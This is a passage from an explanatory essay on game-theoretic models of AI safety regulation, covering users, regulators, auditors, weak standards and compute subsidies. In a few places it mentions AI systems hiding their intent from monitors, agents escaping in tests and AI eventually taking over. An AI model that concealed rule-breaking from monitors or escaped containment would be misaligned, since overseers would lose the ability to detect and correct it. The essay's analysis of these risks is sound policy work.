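If insurers refuse such cover, the refusal is hard to interpret. They may think a disaster is likely, or they may not know how likely it is. They may also fear that several developers using similar methods would fail in the same way and all claim at once, which would be a reason to refuse even if the risk at each developer were small. Even a $1 billion policy would cover only 0.02 percent of the $5 trillion cyberattack in Ball's example, so its price would mostly reflect smaller accidents. The most useful evidence would be an insurer charging two developers different premiums for the same cover and explaining which precautions made the difference.

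## How do users, regulators and developers change one another's behaviour?

Customers and regulators can together make it unprofitable to cut corners, as a small illustration with invented numbers shows. For each customer, a developer saves 3 by cutting safety. Any customer who checks the product notices this and leaves, taking 10 in revenue. A regulator catches the developer 20 percent of the time and fines it 5 per customer. If 10 percent of customers check, the developer's expected loss per customer is

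0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 2,

which is less than the 3 it saves, so it cuts safety. If 25 percent check, the expected loss is 3.5, and it doesn't. The tipping point is 20 percent.

The illustration leaves out how customers and regulators react. Once the product is safe, checking seems a waste of time, and the share of customers who check may fall below 20 percent again. A regulator that finds no offenders may also lose interest. Researchers have built models in which customers, regulators and developers all choose how to act, and in several of these models safe development lasts only if someone always has a reason to check.

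### A game with three players

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users who adopt an AI system or stay away, developers who follow safety rules or break them, and regulators who enforce the rules or save themselves the cost. They use evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require anyone to calculate the best strategy. Instead, users copy more successful users, developers copy more successful developers, and regulators copy more successful regulators. Now and then, someone tries another strategy at random. If B earns d more than A, the chance that A copies B when they meet is

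1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how strongly success influences the choice. With the paper's β of 0.1, A copies an equally successful B half the time and a B who earns 4 more about 60 percent of the time. A slightly more profitable strategy therefore spreads over many encounters.

Imitation is plausible for private users, who may ask friends which chatbot they trust, but less so for the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use the same method in *Both Eyes Open*. They concede that large companies may plan ahead rather than imitate, but consider imitation a useful first approximation.

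The table gives the payoffs when a user adopts the system, using the values from Alalawi and colleagues' simulations with cheap enforcement. The letter ε stands for how good an unsafe product is compared with a safe one, and is negative if the unsafe product does more harm than good.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
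| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

Following the rules costs a developer 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Safe development therefore spreads only while the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, is above one third. But regulators always earn more by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out, and then safe development does too. A larger fine doesn't help, because no regulators are left to impose it. Users then adopt the unsafe product if it is still somewhat useful to them and avoid it if it is harmful.

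Alalawi and colleagues next give regulators a bonus for catching offenders. In one set of simulations, the bonus exceeds the cost of punishing an offender by 1.5. When all users adopt AI, regulators do better by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle. Regulators enforce when many developers are unsafe, developers respond by becoming safe, and regulators then stop enforcing because there are no offenders left to catch. Unsafe development then returns. From other starting points, users never begin to trust AI.

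The remedy that works best in the model is to let users see each regulator's reputation and avoid AI when it is poor. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its funding of 4, which it receives only when people adopt AI. If all developers are safe, a regulator gains by enforcing when 4 times the share of these discerning users exceeds the cost of enforcement. At a cost of 0.5, more than one user in eight must be discerning. At a cost of 5, the regulator loses by enforcing even if every user is discerning. In the simulations, too, safe development and trust spread when enforcement is cheap, but not when it is expensive. Expensive enforcement can leave users worse off, because they wait for an approval that never comes and miss out on products that would have been useful despite their faults.

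This result depends on how regulators are funded. An audit firm that charges for each product would lose income if users stayed away, but a government agency with a fixed budget would not. Alalawi and colleagues also assume that users can learn a regulator's reputation for free and can't adopt without checking while others check.

### When checking takes effort

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) address both of those gaps in *Trust or Check?*. They define trust as checking less often, where checking could mean verifying a chatbot's answers or looking up how an auditor rated it. In their model, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and never check it, and some never adopt it. A third kind checks every round and leaves on finding the product unsafe. A fourth, more trusting kind checks until three rounds in a row have been safe, then checks only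 a quarter of the time. A fifth kind checks less often after repeated bad experiences.

In each round, a developer earns 4 from a user who adopts. Safety costs it 0.5, and in the main simulations the fine for being unsafe is only 0.1. With a user who never checks, the developer earns 3.5 per round if it is safe and 3.9 if it isn't. With a user who checks, an unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses the customer, so it averages 0.39. If everyone begins by adopting and a share q of users check, safety pays when

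3.5 > 3.9(1 − q) + 0.39q,

which is true if q is above about 11 percent. A small group of careful users can therefore protect everyone else.

Careful users give up some of their own benefit to provide this protection. When developers are safe, a user who never checks gets the full benefit of 4, while one who always checks gets 4 minus a deduction for checking. The more trusting careful users check 4.75 times in ten rounds on average, so they lose a little under half of that deduction. Because people copy whoever does best, careful users become rarer until developers can exploit the rest. In simulations with very large populations, developers stay safe if the deduction is small. With a deduction of 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternate. With a deduction of 1, more users adopt AI without checking, developers cut safety, and users then abandon AI.

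In Bashir and colleagues' model, a fine above 0.5, the cost of safety, keeps an already safe market safe even if no user ever checks. Their conclusion that regulation alone is not enough is therefore stronger than their equations support. However, the model assumes that every unsafe developer pays the fine, whether or not anyone has noticed the fault. If a regulator caught only 20 percent of them, the fine would have to exceed 2.5. Even a heavy fine can't restore a market that users have left because the products were harmful, since developers pay it only for products that people use.

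The market is more stable when people experiment. Bashir and colleagues ran another version, in which 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error from their own results. When they picked a strategy at random 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were still safe when checking cost 2, half of what a user gains from a safe product. When they learned faster and hardly experimented, all developers were unsafe even at a cost of 1. Experimenting seems to help because it keeps some users checking, even when checking isn't worth its cost.

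Governments could make checking easier for users by requiring developers to publish audits and test results in a standard form. Journalists and other commentators can also do some of the checking. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds them to the three-party game, where their investigations of developers can act as "soft" regulation.

### How should a government pay auditors?

A government can also leave the checking of AI companies to private firms. Bova and colleagues model a "regulatory market", in which AI companies must hire a private regulator, and *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) applies almost the same model to auditors. In the second model, a good auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit of payoff on each company it audits, because skilled staff and tools are expensive. A poor auditor catches none and breaks even. The government cannot tell in advance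 which auditors are good, and paying them all the same would leave the poor ones better off. The AI companies can tell, and many learn to be safe only when their auditor is good.

A government that rewards auditors for each offender they catch pays only for results, but it also discourages good auditing. Companies behave when a good auditor arrives, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no reward. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting safety. A larger reward doesn't solve this, because a good auditor still can't earn it when companies behave.

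Bova instead recommends paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back if the government later discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. A good auditor keeps the payment because its presence makes companies behave. A poor one loses it. The payment has to be only slightly larger than the extra cost of good work. With a payment of 1.2, the model gives these results:

| Situation | Auditor's net gain if paid for catches | Auditor's net gain if paid in advance |
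|---|---|---|
| Good auditor, companies behave | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor auditor, companies cut safety | 0 | 0 |
| Good auditor, companies cut safety anyway | −0.28 | −0.57 |

Payment in advance works only if audits deter companies. If companies cut safety whatever the auditor does, good auditors lose money under both schemes.

Audits can also do more harm than good. In the model, companies that cut safety develop AI s times as fast and avoid disaster with probability p. Ignoring the direct cost of precautions, two careless companies produce s × p times as much value as two careful ones, so society should want care when s × p is below 1. Without audits, imitation leads companies to be careful only when s × p is below one third. (Both papers print these inequalities the other way round, which doesn't fit their payoffs.) If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60 percent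 risk of disaster, s × p is 0.6, which is between the two thresholds, so audits can help. Bova gives a purely illustrative case for language models with a speed advantage of 4 and a risk of 50 percent, which makes s × p equal to 2. Audits then mostly slow down useful work.

That calculation includes only the companies' gains and losses. When Bova adds harm to outsiders equal to a fifth of the benefit of getting AI early, auditing becomes much more attractive, and the danger of too much regulation matters less.

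Bova finds that a government agency would deter more unsafe behaviour than private auditors with the same detection rate, but would also punish companies when society would gain from speed. Private auditors give up in many of those cases because the work doesn't pay. Bova counts this as an advantage, since governments don't know how large the risks are. That holds only if auditors give up where the danger is small, and not where companies are hard to deter.

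The scheme also depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. Google's break-ins happened in May 2026 but became public only in September, so a government that relied on news reports would have kept paying a negligent auditor for months.

### Why a weak rule can be worse than none

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for hospitals, banks or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that imposing a minimum safety standard only on the second company can make the final product less safe.

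In an example with invented numbers, a developer that faces no rule brings a model's safety to 6, and a hospital software company raises it to 8 because hospitals pay for safety. The government then requires the software company to reach at least 7. The developer knows the software company must now bring the product to 7 regardless, so it saves money by stopping at 3. The software company has to do much more work than before and stops at 7, the legal minimum. Without the rule, the developer would not have risked stopping at 3, because the software company might have stopped at 5 and the product would have sold badly.

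Laufer and colleagues prove that such a weak standard exists in a broad class of cases where each extra improvement costs more than the last and the market rewards both safety and performance. The effect occurs only if the standard is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, and it doesn't occur if the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer.

When suitable standards bind both the developer of the underlying model and the company whose name is on the product, they can raise safety and both companies' profits. Each would gain if both invested more in safety, but each fears that the other will take advantage of its spending. A law that binds both removes that fear. The result therefore supports rules that cover the developer as well as the company selling the product.

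In the model, customers pay for safety, and companies always obey the standard or leave the market. The model is therefore most relevant to faults that a customer such as a hospital would notice. If customers pay nothing for a precaution against loss of control, developers voluntarily spend little on it, so a weak rule can do less damage by prompting them to cut that spending.

### Does cheaper computing power make AI safer?

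Governments could subsidise computing power in the hope that developers use some of it for safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race but may also make the system harder to control.

Whether cheaper computing power helps depends on three quantities. Let α be how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β how quickly performance improves, and θ how much better performance sets safety back. If a developer doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

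2^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, even though they can afford more safety research.

A subsidy for one developer can improve or reduce safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. A moderate subsidy may lead the developer to buy more performance than it can make safe. A very large one puts the developer so far ahead that rivals can hardly compete, so it can stop racing and spend its cheap computing power on safety. A large lead has the same benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Jensen and colleagues add that this benefit may disappear if the developer wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, and not just to win.

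Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful developer often makes disaster more likely if that developer is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals. They tested this by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove it mathematically. A government could partly avoid this problem by providing computing power only for safety work, though a developer might then move its own computing power from safety to performance.

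### Do warning signs keep safety in balance?

All these models leave out public alarm, which is central to an argument made in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to this argument, when AI systems fail visibly, companies, governments and the public become more aware of the risk and put more effort into safety. That reduces visible failures, so awareness stops growing or fades, and safety effort settles at a level where these effects balance. If so, a charity that pays for ordinary safety work may achieve little, because it prevents failures that would have led others to do the same work. It may also save developers money on work they would have paid for to make their products sell.

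How much the charity's work achieves depends on how strongly companies and governments react to failures. Suppose there would be 12 visible failures a year without any safety effort, and each unit of effort prevents one. If companies and governments supply half a unit for every failure they see, they settle at 4 units of effort, and 8 failures remain. If a charity then adds 3 units, the others cut their effort to 3 units and failures fall to 6, so one third of the charity's work is lost. If the others supplied 5 units for every failure, the charity's 3 units would reduce failures only from 2 to 1.5. Five sixths of its work would then be lost, though all of it would be lost only if the reaction were infinitely strong.

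The argument is more convincing for work that only hides warning signs. If the charity's 3 units concealed failures without preventing them, people would see 6 failures and supply only 3 units of real effort, so actual failures would rise from 8 to 9. Something like this could happen if a developer trained a model to stop writing that it intends to break a rule, but not to stop breaking it. The developer's monitors would raise fewer alarms, and its managers would have less reason to look for the cause.

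The months after the Hugging Face break-in partly fit the argument, since OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government all did more about safety. But the White House still preferred voluntary measures, and app data showed no rush to safer chatbots. Safety effort can also rise after each failure and stay higher, instead of returning to an old balance, because laws stay in force until lawmakers repeal them and researchers don't forget methods that work.

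Some people conclude that more warning signs would be welcome before AI becomes powerful enough to take control, because they could lead to laws or a treaty. One objection is that failures harm people, such as the victims of a break-in. The first serious failure might also be irreversible. If each visible failure in the example had a 1 percent chance of being irreversible, the yearly risk of an irreversible failure would be 7.7 percent with 8 failures a year and 5.9 percent with 6. The charity's work would be valuable even though others reduced their own effort in response.

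The September argument accounts for part of this objection. The argument applies only until AI systems are able to take over, because after that a lack of safety would lead to a takeover rather than a warning. From then on, containing AI systems becomes very important. But nobody knows when that point will come, and a developer that waits for it before strengthening its containment may act too late.

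Warnings can also come from events that harm no one. A test in a closed environment can reveal a dangerous ability, and a duty to report near misses would let lawmakers learn from failures that did no damage. Awareness depends on what people find out, so disclosure can raise it while safety work reduces the number of failures. The argument is therefore a good reason to fund disclosure, political work and research that companies would not do on their own, but not to leave known weaknesses unrepaired.

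### Which of these assumptions has anyone measured?

Nobody has measured how many users check a developer's safety before adopting its product. The 11 percent threshold depends on the payoffs Bashir and colleagues chose, and the threshold in a real market could be very different. Surveys of what users notice don't measure how many read an audit or would stop using a product because of it. A user who checks every answer for mistakes may never have heard of the tests in which AI agents escaped.

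The share of unsafe practices that regulators and auditors detect is also unknown. Bova uses 60 percent because that rate brings companies' choices closest to society's interests in the model, not because any auditor has achieved it. To calculate a real rate, researchers would need to know how many unsafe practices auditors missed as well as how many they found. The three break-ins that Anthropic's monitoring missed are too few to estimate a rate, and they involve a company's own checks rather than a regulator's.

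Some of the other quantities are partly known. Governments publish the maximum fines in their laws and the budgets of their testing institutes. The models also depend on how much a developer saves by cutting safety, but companies publish almost nothing from which to calculate this. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that more computing power improves results on some safety tests, but far less research exists on this than on how computing power affects performance. They choose values for θ, which determines whether cheaper computing power helps, instead of estimating it.

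The evidence is weakest on how people react to one another. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the users, developers and regulators, so it can't show how real users and regulators behave. Alalawi and colleagues call for testing their predictions against real-world evidence. The main evidence on how people react to visible failures comes from a single summer.
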